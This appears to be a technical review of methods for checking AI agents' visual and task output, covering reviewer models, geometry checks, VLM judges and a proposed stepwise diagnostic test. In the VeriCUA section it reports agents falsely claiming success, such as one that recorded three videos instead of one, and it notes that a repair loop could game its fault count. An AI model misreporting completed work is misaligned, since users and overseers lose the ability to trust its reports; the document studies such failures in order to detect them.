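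For visual work, the researchers built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a brick-breaking game, an animated concert poster, a 3D lamp configurator and a page for exploring messy sales data. They tested seven of the 17 designs on it. People from a company's data team compared each result with one the same model had produced without the added check. They didn't know which result was which, and they could click, drag and play before deciding. The net preference is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The last column of the table is the simple mean of the six remaining models.

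| Design | All seven models | Qwen3.8-Max | Other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start | −3.2 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Reminder after each edit | −3.2 | +2.8 | −4.3 |
| Late request to recheck | +2.7 | +4.3 | +2.2 |
| Reviewer with the agent's full history | +13.2 | +71.1 | +3.6 |
| The same, with compulsory viewing | +21.6 | +92.0 | +9.8 |
| Reviewer with only the changes | +21.2 | +82.8 | +11.0 |
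| The same, with compulsory viewing | +23.8 | +90.5 | +12.7 |

Telling the agent to look at its own work had almost no effect, whether the message came early or late. The late message explicitly told it to render anything a person would look at. All four reviewer designs did better on average. Both designs in which the reviewer received only the changes had a positive result for every model, which would be unlikely by chance.

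The size of the benefit is much less certain. Qwen3.8-Max gained 71 to 92 points from a reviewer, and the study doesn't explain why. Without that model, the average gains are between 4 and 13 points. The sample is also small. Each overall figure comes from at most 252 pairs (18 tasks, seven models and two runs), so if ties were rare, its standard error would be about 6 points. The real uncertainty is larger because all the pairs share the same 18 tasks.

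The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fresh context either. The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which was different from all the coding models, so the gain could come from using a second model with different weaknesses. Some of the coding models can't process images at all. When they used the viewing tool, they received a written description from Qwen3.7-Plus, which puts their self-checks at a disadvantage. The critic used by Zheng and colleagues was the same model as the agent, so the extra defects it reported do point to the context.

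### What the reviewer should see

On VisualBench, reviewers did better when they received only the task and the agent's changes than when they also received its whole history of reasoning and actions, by 8.0 points when viewing was not compulsory and 2.2 when it was. The history contains the kind of claims that models in *Seeing Is Not Checking* adopted, such as that a page works or that a chart matches the data. The instructions told the reviewer to treat every such claim as a hypothesis and try to disprove it, but that may not be enough.

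The coding results don't fit this explanation as well. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, reviewers given the full history raised accuracy by 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for reviewers given only the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, neither was clearly better. The history can be useful when it shows which tests the agent ran. Claims are also easier to check against text, which may be why the history did less harm in coding. A visual check loses little when the history is left out, and on the two coding benchmarks, reviewers given the full history cost 29 to 43% more per run than those given only the changes.

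Requiring reviewers to look at the output added 2.6 points for those with only the changes and 8.4 points for those with the full history. Reviewers had to render anything a person would look at, cite what they saw on the screen, and mark anything they hadn't viewed as unverified. They also had to look again after each interaction and, for moving scenes, compare two captures taken several seconds apart, because a frozen animation looks fine in a single frame. The rule is sensible, but these gains could be chance, since the difference between two designs has a standard error of about 9 points by the same rough calculation as above.

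The reviewer had its viewing tool only in the versions with compulsory viewing, so the reviewers that scored +21.2 did so without it, presumably by running the work and reading its code and output. Most of the benefit on VisualBench seems to come from finding things that don't function. This is consistent with the raters' instructions, which put missing functions ahead of visual polish for most tasks. The study is good evidence for having a reviewer, but it provides little evidence of whether that reviewer would notice a clipped label.

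The reviewer's own ability also limits how much it can help, and its advice can make a layout worse. In *VisJudge-Bench*, feedback from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered the scores of three of the four models that received it, while feedback from a judge trained on charts raised the scores of all four.

In the standard design that Zhang and colleagues tested, the agent gets one set of objections, and the harness accepts its next version without another review, so no reviewer would see if a repair pushed a label off the slide. On Terminal-Bench, allowing a second round raised average accuracy from 62.7% to 65.6%, though it lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%. Four reviewers working separately in a single round reached 65.8%, close to the 66.1% from four rounds, and cost 19% less in total. The researchers didn't try extra rounds or reviewers on the visual tasks.

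## Measuring the layout in code

When a page is written in code, a geometry check can read the exact positions of its elements from the rendered page, while a reviewer has to estimate them by eye. The check then calculates which elements overlap, run off the page or have text cut off. It uses no visual tokens and gives the same result every time, so it suits cases that VLMs judge badly, such as small gaps and labels that barely touch.

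### From rectangles to faults

The program has to render the page first, because the source code doesn't show where a line of text will wrap. A script then gets the rectangle around each element from the browser. *AeSlides* (Pan et al.) opens each slide in Playwright and runs JavaScript that collects the rectangles and the tree of elements. Presentation programs offer similar data. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, takes each element's position and size from Google Slides and converts them into rectangles.

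Suppose the revenue slide is 1,500 by 844 pixels and its title has wrapped onto a second line. The browser returns these positions, in pixels from the top left corner.

| Text box | Left | Top | Right | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 75 | 60 | 975 | 180 |
| Number above the West's bar | 700 | 165 | 780 | 195 |

The overlap runs from the larger of the two left edges to the smaller of the two right edges, and likewise from top to bottom:

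- width = min(975, 780) − max(75, 700) = 80
- height = min(180, 195) − max(60, 165) = 15

The overlap's width and height are both positive, so the boxes share 80 × 15 = 1,200 square pixels. *EcoVid* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system that makes explainer videos from code, divides this area by the area of the smaller box. Here that is 1,200 / 2,400, so the title covers half of the number's box. When the title fitted on one line, its bottom edge was at 120, so the overlap's height would be 120 − 165 = −45. A negative result means the boxes don't overlap.

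The same arithmetic finds content that runs off the page. If the source note extends from 820 to 850 pixels and the slide ends at 844, 6 of the note's 30 pixels are below the edge, so 20% of its height is missing. Truncated text can be found by comparing the width the text needs with the width of its box, both of which the browser provides. A label that needs 260 pixels in a 200-pixel box has 60 pixels of overflow, which are cut off if the box hides overflow and spill out otherwise.

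### Tolerances and intended overlaps

Many text boxes overlap without a visible fault because they include empty space above and below the letters. In *Interaction Scaling*, a study of feedback for agents, Li and Shi (2026) therefore count an overlap between two texts only if it is at least 6 pixels. Yan and colleagues instead set a limit on the shared area.

Neither kind of limit works for every element. Suppose the dashed target line is 1,000 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, and runs straight through the West's number. The overlap is 2 pixels high and covers 160 square pixels, or 8% of the area of the line, the smaller element. A limit of 6 pixels or 10% would miss this fault, so lines need a stricter rule than text boxes.

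Wide boxes cause the opposite error, a false alarm. The title's box extends to 975 pixels even if its second line is one short word that ends at 300, far from the number. Browsers can also return a separate rectangle for each line of text, which avoids this error.

The check also has to exclude overlaps the designer intended. Pan and colleagues skip pairs in which one element contains the other, such as a card and the text inside it, and instead check whether the inner element sticks out. The target line and the bars don't contain each other, so they need a separate rule that lets the line cross a bar but not a number. An agent that planned the slide can write such rules.

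People's judgments can help set these rules. For *EditPPT*, a system that edits existing PowerPoint decks, Kim, Jung and Choo (2026) had a person review faults that a program had measured. The reviewer seldom objected when text spilled out of a box with no visible border, so the program now counts such spills only when the border is visible.

The measurements are valid only for the program that made them. Kim and colleagues adapted an earlier version of their system to Google Slides and to direct editing of the file, but neither version could measure how much space the text takes up when displayed. It may therefore be possible to measure a text box's frame but not where its text ends. When the researchers opened and saved decks without editing them, Google Slides changed 19.4% of the shapes in a typical deck, partly because it substituted fonts, and LibreOffice changed 4.5%.

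### Fifteen figures and two verdicts

Li and Shi compared a geometry check with a VLM judge on 15 dense diagrams in the style of academic papers. The judge viewed screenshots and rated 14 of them "perfect". The geometry check found only 3 diagrams without faults, so the judge passed at least 11 of the 12 faulty ones.

Li and Shi give two causes. Screenshots have a fixed size, so anything beyond the frame is cropped off before the model receives the image. Overlaps inside the frame may be too small for the model to see. They conclude that the judge is "structurally blind" to layout and that a better prompt would not help.

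The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The judge was asked only about content, such as whether the required parts were present, so a diagram with overlapping titles could still pass. In one that did, "MSA Processing" is printed over "MSA Representation". Small size is unlikely to explain why the judge missed two superimposed titles, especially as it also received the diagrams in full-resolution tiles. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly about overlap, it found 78% of the cases.

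Capturing the full page also avoids cropping, and makes it obvious that one of the study's slides overflows its frame by more than half the frame's height. The 14 perfect ratings are therefore good evidence that a judge asked about content won't report layout faults, but they don't show how many it would find if asked about layout and given the whole page.

### Repairs guided by measurements

Li and Shi also tested whether measurements help a model repair its work. Claude Sonnet 4 made a slide, figure, web page or animation, and the geometry check measured it. The same model then used the measurements to list faults and revised the code, for up to three rounds. The check detected overlaps, overflow, and rows of boxes with unequal sizes, ragged edges or uneven gaps. It measured web pages at two widths and animations at several moments.

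| Material | Tasks | Runs | Faults per item before | Faults per item after | Change | Runs improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic figures | 20 | 60 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −74% | 17 / 2 |
| Slides | 12 | 36 | 1.25 | 0.33 | −73% | 13 / 1 |
| Web pages | 20 | 60 | 16.1 | 8.5 | −47% | 33 / 2 |
| Animations | 20 | 60 | 16.9 | 10.2 | −40% | 34 / 7 |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude, the loop removed 93% of the faults on the slides.

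The researchers then replaced the geometry report with a VLM's comments on a screenshot. This increased the number of faults on slides, and figures also seemed to get worse. The VLM's edits broke alignment about as often as they fixed it.

Li and Shi explain the contrast with what they call the coverage principle, that feedback helps only as far as its source can observe the fault. They found a similar pattern in code. A linter, a program that checks source code without running it, added nothing to a model's own critique when the bugs appeared only at run time. Both methods ended with 13 of 15 tasks solved, while feedback from running the tests ended with 14 and used about 40% as many tokens.

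By the same principle, a geometry check can catch some errors that a VLM misses. The judges in *ScreenProof*, for example, often missed letters that were slightly too close together. A program can read the letter spacing of every label from the page's styles and list the labels whose spacing differs from that of their neighbours.

### How far to trust the 73%

The slide result comes from only 12 tasks. The model attempted each one three times, and 22 of the 36 runs ended with as many faults as they started with. The statistical test treats the other 14 runs as independent, although several may be attempts at the same task. On average, the loop removed slightly less than one fault per slide.

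The main model, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, is also old, and newer models lay out pages differently and read small details better. The result with Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests that measurements help other models too, but Li and Shi did not retest the screenshot reviewer with a current VLM.

More seriously, the same instrument guides the repairs and scores them. The loop also keeps its best-scoring version, so some improvement is guaranteed. The loop could even lower the count by deleting a label or shrinking the text, which would make the slide worse. Li and Shi answer that the screenshot reviewer got no such improvement on the same measure. This shows that revision alone doesn't lower the count, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the repaired slides, which they leave to future work to test.

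Some of the reported details are inconsistent. Twelve runs ended with more faults than they started with, which couldn't happen if the loop kept the version with the fewest faults, so it must have used a score other than the fault count to choose versions. The comparison of reviewers supposedly allowed one round of revision, but its reductions for the geometry check, 73% and 74%, are the same as those in the table for up to three rounds, so it's unclear how many rounds produced them.

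A better test would use one method to guide the repairs and another to score them. Tian and colleagues do this in ReDeck. Its agent receives measured positions, but the published share of clean slides comes from the GPT-5.4 judge, which looks at the rendered slides.

VisualBench and *Interaction Scaling* measured different things, which may explain why people preferred reviewed work in the first while screenshot feedback did harm in the second. The human raters in VisualBench cared most about whether things functioned, so a reviewer who got a dead button repaired but left two cards uneven would please them while raising the number of geometric faults. Zhang and colleagues also let their reviewers run the work, while the reviewer in *Interaction Scaling* had only a screenshot.

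*Agentic Authoring of Interactive Multiview Visualizations in Genomics* (2026) found that adding a reviewer had no significant effect on how good the charts looked (p = 0.488).

### What coordinates leave out

A program can compare the colour of text with that of a plain background, and EcoVid does this and also checks for a minimum font size. When the background is a photograph, the page's styles contain only the name of the image file, so the program would have to analyse the pixels behind the text. The background also changes from letter to letter, so white letters can be readable over a dark hill but disappear in the clouds above it.

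A picture's position and size don't indicate what it shows, so every coordinate can be correct even if the revenue slide shows the wrong company's headquarters. PowerPoint's programming interface doesn't describe pictures either, so Kim and colleagues' system has a VLM write a caption for each one.

Emphasis is also hard to measure from coordinates. A slide whose title, footnote and least important number are equally bold can pass every test for overlap and margins. Rules about font sizes catch some of these cases, but they can't determine which number the audience should notice.

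Code cannot measure the bars and labels of a chart inserted as an image file, because the page contains only one rectangle for the whole chart. The same is true of charts drawn on a canvas, an area that a web page paints pixel by pixel. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), an Alibaba project in which agents rebuild existing applications, therefore splits its tests between programs and a VLM. The programs check exact text and the state of buttons and fields, while the VLM judges layout, colour and canvas content from screenshots.

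### Programs first, visual review last

Each method catches faults that the other misses, so several systems run both, starting with the one that needs less compute. In SeaSlides, build diagnostics first report missing files and code that doesn't compile. Scripts then check for blank pages, signs of overflow and unmet requirements such as the number of slides. The final visual review checks for weak hierarchy, poor contrast and badly rendered formulas. If a stage fails, the agent gets the error message and must fix the fault before the next stage runs.

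Fang and colleagues removed each stage in turn. Without the scripted checks, the average score fell by 0.09 in the version that writes HTML and by 0.29 in the version that uses Typst, a typesetting language. Without the visual review, it fell by 0.15 in the HTML version and 0.11 in the Typst version. Neither stage was clearly more useful, since each test was one run on 40 tasks and differences of about 0.1 could be chance. Removing the build diagnostics had the largest effect, leaving only 21 of the 40 Typst decks usable.

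EcoVid applies the same order to video. It measures the layout at regular intervals, so it also finds elements that collide only while they are moving. It merges consecutive reports of the same collision and sends the agent a short text listing the elements, the time of the collision and a suggested shift. The agent fixes all the faults together and the program measures again, still without producing any video frames. Once the program finds no more faults, the agent sees nine frames on one sheet and may revise the video once. Yan and colleagues report that the whole system, which also saves tokens in other ways, used up to 84% fewer tokens and left layout defects at 2.8%.

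A harness can run such a check after every edit, whether or not the agent chooses to look. This would help current models, which often don't look at their finished work. In *RECREATIONWORLD*, GPT-6 Astra restarted its application and looked at it after the last code change in only 29.1% of runs. Qwen3.8-Max had the highest rate of the four models analysed, at 47.5%.

### When a visual check is worth its cost

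Visual review is off by default in EditPPT. After each edit, a program compares every object on the slide with its earlier state, and a language model reads the list of changes to find missed targets and unwanted edits. This check can't detect text that overflows or runs into a picture. The researchers therefore examined 3,149 edited slides whose appearance had changed and found that 116 (3.7%) had a new visual fault. For example, one edit changed the font on every slide and also turned white text in a dark box black.

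Two people then judged 88 of these slides without knowing the labels, and at least one of them confirmed the fault on 72. Visual faults affected only 12 of the 272 tasks that passed the object check. When faults are this rare, rendering every slide and having a model check it may not be worthwhile for a working draft, although one unreadable slide can spoil a deck that goes to a client.

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to do the visual check for users who want it, using slides with faults they had introduced through edits. The model compares each slide before and after an edit, and it judged 93.2% of held-out examples correctly, up from about 60% before training. Real decks are harder because faults are rare in them. If the model is equally accurate on faulty and sound slides and 3.7% of slides have a fault, only about a third of the slides it flags will have one.

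The model's repairs were less reliable than its verdicts. The researchers chose 40 slides where the result of a repair was easy to see. On the 37 with a real fault, the repair removed it in 20 cases, reduced it in 6 and didn't help in 11, including one that got worse. The other three slides had no fault, but the model had flagged them by mistake, and its repairs damaged two of them. Every repair changed a font size or moved or resized a shape. It made the black text on the dark box smaller, for example, when the slide needed a different colour.

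### Testing a claim of success against stored data

The same idea applies to an agent's claim that it has finished. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for agents that operate phone and desktop applications. After the agent stops, the verifier inspects the application, lists what must be true if the task is done, and reads files, databases and settings to check each item. It can use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but never as proof.

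In one case, an agent was asked to record one video but recorded three and reported success. A VLM judge and a checking script that a model had written for the task both accepted the report. VeriCUA rejected it because the phone's media store contained three new clips. Across three test environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the false reports of completion. The table shows the share of failed runs that each method accepted as successful.

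| Environment | VLM judge | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

The comparison somewhat favours VeriCUA. It could abstain when the evidence was insufficient, which the study counted as a rejection, while the VLM judge had to decide every time. The judge also saw only the final screen. But VeriCUA was right in 89 to 95% of the runs it decided, and the judge was right in 72 to 78% of all runs.

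A program can test a slide agent's claims in the same way, by confirming that the deck is saved, that it has 20 slides and that every picture file exists. But stored data can hide a visual fault. A program that reads only the stored value of 4.2 million would pass the label for the North, even though the slide shows 4.

Visual checks still help after the stored data has been checked. On a set of AndroidWorld runs, Sun and colleagues combined three rounds of checks on stored data and the interface's structure, and the verdicts matched the official result in about 81% of cases. Agreement rose to 87% when they added a round that also used screenshots and image files.

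## How to test whether an agent failed to see or failed to look

Suppose an agent makes slides that contain 200 known faults and finds 80 of them, for a recall of 40%. It could get that score by opening a render only 40% of the time and catching every fault when it does, or by studying every slide and still missing 60% of the faults. A rule that makes the agent look would help only in the first case.

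### Why one score is not enough

A model can answer correctly without seeing the evidence. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) put extra questions to two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, to find out why each answer was right or wrong. For one question, the model had to draw a box around the relevant object, which tests whether it has located the evidence. For another, it was given a written description instead of the image, which tests whether it can reason from the evidence.

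On V\*, the set of questions about small objects in photos, Qwen answered 59% correctly when each image was limited to 256 visual tokens, but it drew a correct box around the object for only 25%. For 37% of the questions, the answer was right but the box was wrong. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since Qwen scored 33% with no image. In other cases, it may have seen the object but drawn the box carelessly.

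In the same study, a remedy helped much more when it matched the cause of the failure. When the researchers gave Qwen at least four times as many visual tokens on questions where its box was wrong, its accuracy on V\* rose from 59% to 81%. When they gave it longer reasoning on those questions instead, its accuracy stayed at 59%. On a set of geometry problems, where reasoning was the main weakness, the matching remedy raised accuracy from 54% to 72%, while the mismatched one raised it only to 56%. The researchers needed the answer key to tell which part had failed, and a tester who plants faults on a page also has such a key.

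### Six steps from free run to fresh context

The test below is a proposal that combines several published designs. No published study appears to run all of its steps on the same faults.

The agent makes its page as usual. Before the agent's final check, the harness adds one fault that is visible only in the render. It might install a font with wider letters, so that a title wraps, or add a style rule at display time that clips a label. If the harness changed the agent's script, the agent could find the fault by rereading the code, and the test would no longer measure vision. The harness then saves the agent's files and conversation, and every later step starts from that saved state.

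1. *Free run.* The agent finishes the task in its own way and then lists any faults it knows of. The harness records every image that enters the model's context.
2. *Compulsory view.* The harness puts an image of the current page into the context, made with the agent's usual capture settings, and asks for the same list. A miss that disappears here is a failure to look.
3. *Complete capture.* The agent receives the whole page at native resolution, in tiles if necessary, so that nothing is cropped off or shrunk. A miss that disappears here is a capture loss.
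4. *Marked region.* The tester points to the place on the same image, at the same size, and asks a direct question, such as whether a line crosses the number. A miss that disappears here is a search failure.
5. *Enlarged region.* The agent also receives an enlarged crop of the place. A miss that disappears here came from too coarse a view.
6. *Fresh context.* A new instance of the same model gets the same images and question, without the script, the history or the agent's claims. A miss that disappears here is a failure to use the evidence.

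The tester assigns each missed fault to the first step that repairs it. Whatever survives all six steps is a perceptual limit.

Each step has a precedent. *VISTA* records whether agents open their design images. In Zhang and colleagues' study of 17 verification designs, reviewers couldn't mark a visual requirement as met until they had viewed a render. Sun and colleagues marked defects with a red box, and Ge and colleagues assigned each failure to the least demanding second look that repaired it. The last step follows from Lyu and colleagues' finding that false statements in a model's own reasoning can override an image it reads correctly without them.

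### A worked example

Suppose the tester plants 200 faults and the agent misses 120 in the free run. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Step | Misses repaired | Misses left | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free run | – | 120 | – | – |
| Compulsory view | 40 | 80 | Failure to look | Harness supplies a current render before the agent can finish |
| Complete capture | 10 | 70 | Capture loss | Capture the full page at full size |
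| Marked region | 25 | 45 | Search failure | Ask about each element in turn |
| Enlarged region | 20 | 25 | Too coarse a view | Crop and enlarge small details |
| Fresh context | 10 | 15 | Failure to use the evidence | Reviewer without the agent's history |
| None of these | – | 15 | Perceptual limit | Geometry check or a person |

Perceptual limits account for just 15 of the 120 misses, or 12.5%, so replacing the model with one that has sharper vision would probably fix few of them. A third of the misses can be fixed by changing only the harness. This breakdown can't be inferred from the 40% recall alone.

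The remedies build on one another. The 20 misses in the fifth step disappeared when the agent had a complete, current capture and knew where to look. A zoom tool alone would prevent few of them if the agent never opened a render.

Adopting every remedy also wouldn't be enough for the agent to reach the 92.5% recall (185 of 200) that the table implies. The tester knew which place to mark, but an agent has to ask about every element. If a slide has 50 elements and the model raises a false alarm on 2% of direct questions, it will flag something on 64% of faultless slides (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

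### Separating a repair from luck

Some misses would disappear if the tester repeated the free run. In *VIABLE*, a benchmark of models that judge answers written for blind people, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same judgments three times. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict all three times on 66% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 90%.

The stepwise test makes this worse because the agent gets five more chances to find each fault it missed. If it has a 20% chance of finding a certain fault at each step, regardless of what it is given, it has a 67% chance of finding it at least once in those five tries, and the tester would wrongly credit the step where that happened. The tester should therefore run every step several times, including the first, and count a fault as found only if the agent finds it in most runs. With five runs per step, the chance of counting this fault as found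 at any one step falls from 20% to 6%. For uses where the agent must be right every time, pass^k is the better measure.

The marked and enlarged steps need a second control, a random region of equal size, because an extra image can change the answer regardless of its content. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, built this control into the training of agents that crop images. From the same point in a run, they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer when it answered at once, after it saw the crop it had asked for, and after it saw random patches of the same size. They called a crop "needed" if this probability was higher after the crop than when the model answered at once, and "used" if it was higher than after the random patches, by more than a small margin in each case.

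Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 0.60 without a crop, 0.90 after the real crop and 0.88 on average after random patches. The real crop raises the probability by 0.30, but that is only 0.02 more than random patches do, so almost any patch would have done as well. Averaged over three benchmarks, 47 to 84% of the crops made by existing open agents failed at least one of the two tests. When Peng and colleagues rewarded only crops that passed both, the failing share fell to 31 to 36%. With a commercial model that doesn't report probabilities, a tester can use the share of correct answers over repeated runs instead.

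A random crop may contain the fault by chance, so *VisualNeedle* (2026), a visual search benchmark, includes a version that keeps the target out of the random crops. The benchmark also returns black, blurred or pixelated crops. Blurring greatly reduced accuracy even though the coarse scene was still visible, so accuracy must have depended heavily on the fine detail in the crops.

The third control is a copy of each page without the fault, which goes through the same steps with the same place marked. Suppose 70 misses reach the marked step, and the agent now reports a fault on 25 of those pages but also on 10 of the 70 faultless copies. It may tend to answer yes about marked places. If this tendency is the same on both sets, the share of faults it really detects is (25/70 − 10/70) / (1 − 10/70), or 25%, so the step has repaired about 18 misses rather than 25.

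### Why a blank image can mislead

Running the agent without an image shows which faults it can infer from the code or the wording of the question, but not whether it uses the image when it has one. Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a pig with an extra leg. When they replaced the picture with a grey one, 95% of Qwen's answers about the number of parts changed, which suggests that Qwen relied on the picture.

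They then compared each altered picture with its original. The question was the same for both, so any habit of giving the usual answer affected both equally. The measure was the share of pairs with different answers among those where the model had drawn a different number of boxes:

P(answer changes | boxes change)

For Qwen this was 11%. In the other pairs, it boxed the parts differently but gave the same count. It gave the familiar count for 76% of the altered items when it had the picture, and for 17% when it didn't. The picture seems to have prompted the familiar answer instead of correcting it.

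A copy of the slide without the fault is a better "wrong image" than a blank one. If the agent reports the same fault after the harness swaps in the copy, its report doesn't depend on the fault in the picture. If it reports no fault in either version, it may be describing the slide it meant to make.

### What the order of steps assumes

The tester credits each repair to one step, but a miss can have several causes. Suppose the log shows that the agent never viewed 70 of the 120 pages with missed faults. The compulsory view repaired 40 of them, so the other 30 had a second cause, such as small text. Those 30 appear further down the table, even though the agent never looked at them. The total number of unviewed pages therefore has to come from the log, because the table shows only how many needed nothing more than a view.

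Failure to use the evidence is especially easy to undercount because the fresh context comes last in the stepwise test. By then, the tester has marked and enlarged the place, which may already have overcome the agent's belief. Ding and colleagues found that when they put Qwen's boxes before the question, its answers followed the boxes in 61% of pairs, up from 11%. Marking had fixed a failure to use the evidence, but the stepwise test would record it as a search failure. To measure this effect, a tester can give a random half of the misses a fresh context directly after the complete capture.

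A new instance with a fresh context also lacks the data behind a label, so the tester should ask it only to read the label.

The causes also depend on the images the agent starts with. Ge and colleagues shrank the first image either heavily or moderately, and found 304 questions that zooming in fixed in both cases. Of these, 45% needed new pixels when the image was heavily shrunk, compared with 16% when it was moderately shrunk. A tester who changes the capture setting therefore has to repeat the test, even if the model and the faults stay the same.

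### What marking gives away

Marking a place gives the agent a hint that something is wrong there, so the tester should mark correct places as often as faulty ones and ask the same neutral question about each. The mark can also hide the fault, for example when a red outline covers a two-pixel gap. The tester can avoid this by leaving a margin between the box and the marked place, or by giving the coordinates in text instead.

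Giving a model the correct region makes it look more capable than it would be on its own. When Ge and colleagues let the models draw their own boxes on the most heavily shrunken images, the second looks left unrepaired 33 to 78% of the failures that a zoom into the correct region had repaired. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap, with 54.7% accuracy when its search method chose the crops and 68.0% when people did. The study attributes the gap to search and the remaining errors to reasoning. But all these figures come from crops, which enlarge a region as well as pointing to it, so they can't show how many errors marking the region alone would have repaired.

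Models sometimes miss a fault even after the image is marked, because they don't know what counts as a fault. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) tested five frontier models on questions that could refer to more than one object in an image. When the researchers annotated the image but gave no guidance on how to decide, the models made the right decision 18.3% of the time on average. With a structured decision process, they were right 89.4% of the time. Gemini was an exception and improved substantially with the annotations alone.

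The direct question in the marked step should therefore ask what the model sees rather than whether it is a flaw. If the model can say that one word is alone on the last line but didn't report it, it needs a rule about such endings. If the question asked for a judgment instead, the stepwise test would count the miss as a search failure or even a perceptual limit.

### Planted faults and natural ones

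Planting faults gives the tester a label for each error, but some of those labels are wrong. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert errors into correct written answers, and two annotators checked 200 of the results. The intended error was present in 94.8%, and 6.8% contained an unintended one. Sun and colleagues found wrong labels even more often in the phone screens they checked by hand.

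Such errors end up at the bottom of the table. If 5% of the 200 planted faults don't show in the render, the agent has nothing to find on those 10 pages, and no step can repair the misses. These 10 misses would make up two thirds of the 15 apparent perceptual limits. Before counting a miss as a perceptual limit, a person should look at the enlarged region and confirm that the fault is visible.

Planted faults can also be subtler than an agent's usual mistakes, such as a title that runs into a chart. In *ScreenProof*, a typical colour fault changed a thin accent that covered only 2.6% of the pixels in its box. A test with such subtle faults would exaggerate the share of faults that an agent can see only after enlarging the image.

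Planting only one fault per page avoids the risk that faults distract the agent from one another. In *VIABLE*, GPT-5.4 identified the kind of error in 52.6% of answers with one inserted error, but identified both in only 20.6% of answers with two. If identifying one error did not affect the chance of identifying the other, the second figure would be about 28%. However, the two tests had slightly different rules, and the errors were in text rather than page layout.

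The largest difference between planted and natural faults is probably that natural ones can follow from the agent's own decisions. An agent that chose the wrong number format treats the resulting label as correct, but it made no decision that would lead it to accept a planted font change. A test with planted faults may therefore undercount cases where the agent fails to use the evidence. A tester can check this by having people find natural faults in a smaller set of the agent's pages and running those faults through the same steps.

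### How many faults a test needs

An agent that finds every fault in a small test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is 5%, the chance that it finds all of n independent faults is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Finding 59 out of 59 therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because an agent with a miss rate of 5% or more would find all 59 less than 5% of the time.

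| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the number of faults before the test. If the tester keeps adding faults after a miss until the total looks good enough, the claim will be too strong.

The numbers apply to each kind of fault separately. If 200 faults are spread evenly over ten kinds, there are 20 of each, and finding all 20 supports only the claim that the miss rate for that kind is below 14%. The faults must also be independent. Fifty-nine clipped labels on copies of one template are closer to one test than to 59, and running the same fault 59 times shows only how consistent the agent is on that fault. The same table works for false alarms, with faultless pages in place of faults.

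Splitting the misses by cause requires even larger samples. In the worked example, the compulsory view repaired 40 of 120 misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 26 to 42%. The fresh context and the complete capture each repaired 10, which gives an interval of about 5 to 15% for each. The test can show that failure to look is the more common cause, but it can't reliably rank the fresh context against the complete capture.

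### Separating a model's ability from its tool

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* Training a model to crop and zoom raises its scores, but it may have become better at using the tool or better at reading images. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with this tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They tested each model on six benchmarks at 21 points during training, with and without the tool.

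Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 65% without the tool and from 54% to 71% with it. That is a gain of 15 points without the tool and 17 with it. The tool's advantage grew from 4 points to 6, so the tool accounts for only 2 of the 17 points.

In the real experiment, changes in the tool's advantage made up 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL, adding up the size of the changes over training. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank because the model improved faster without the tool than with it. A control supports this reading. When tested without the tool, models that had gone through the same training without it were almost as accurate as models trained with it, at 64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL.

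The researchers then split the tool's net gain into the errors it corrected and the errors it introduced. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 questions without the tool. With the tool available, it calls the tool on 20 of those and gets 8 right, a gain of 8 points. If it also calls the tool on 30 of the 60 questions it could already answer and gets 3 of them wrong, the net gain is 5 points. The full calculation also includes answers that change without a call, merely because the prompt now describes a tool.

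During training, the harm fell steadily while the gain levelled off or declined, partly because the questions a model still fails become harder as it improves. The models learned to avoid damage from the tool more than to solve new problems with it. In the stepwise test, the faults an agent still misses also become harder as it improves. If a better agent misses only 30 faults, 15 of them because of perceptual limits, that share is 50% instead of 12.5%, although its perception is no worse. Testers should therefore compare agents by the number of misses on the same set of faults, not by the shares.

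Ma and colleagues also looked at why Qwen2.5-VL still failed. From three of the benchmarks, they took 370 questions that the model failed without the tool, both before and after training, and still failed with it. The model hadn't called the tool on 271 of these. They sampled 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. In the 99 failures where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong area in 52. In 37, the crop was right and showed enough evidence, but the model still answered wrongly. In the other 10, the detail was still too small or unclear after zooming.

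If the sample is typical, about 60% of the 370 failures were missed calls, 14% were wrong crops and 10% were unused evidence. Only 3% involved details too hard to see even in the right crop. These groups resemble the causes in the stepwise test, but the model already had the whole image, so a missed call wasn't a complete failure to look. The researchers also labelled the failures by reading them, without supplying the right crop to see whether the answer changed. In some of the missed calls, the model would probably have failed for another reason even if it had made the call.

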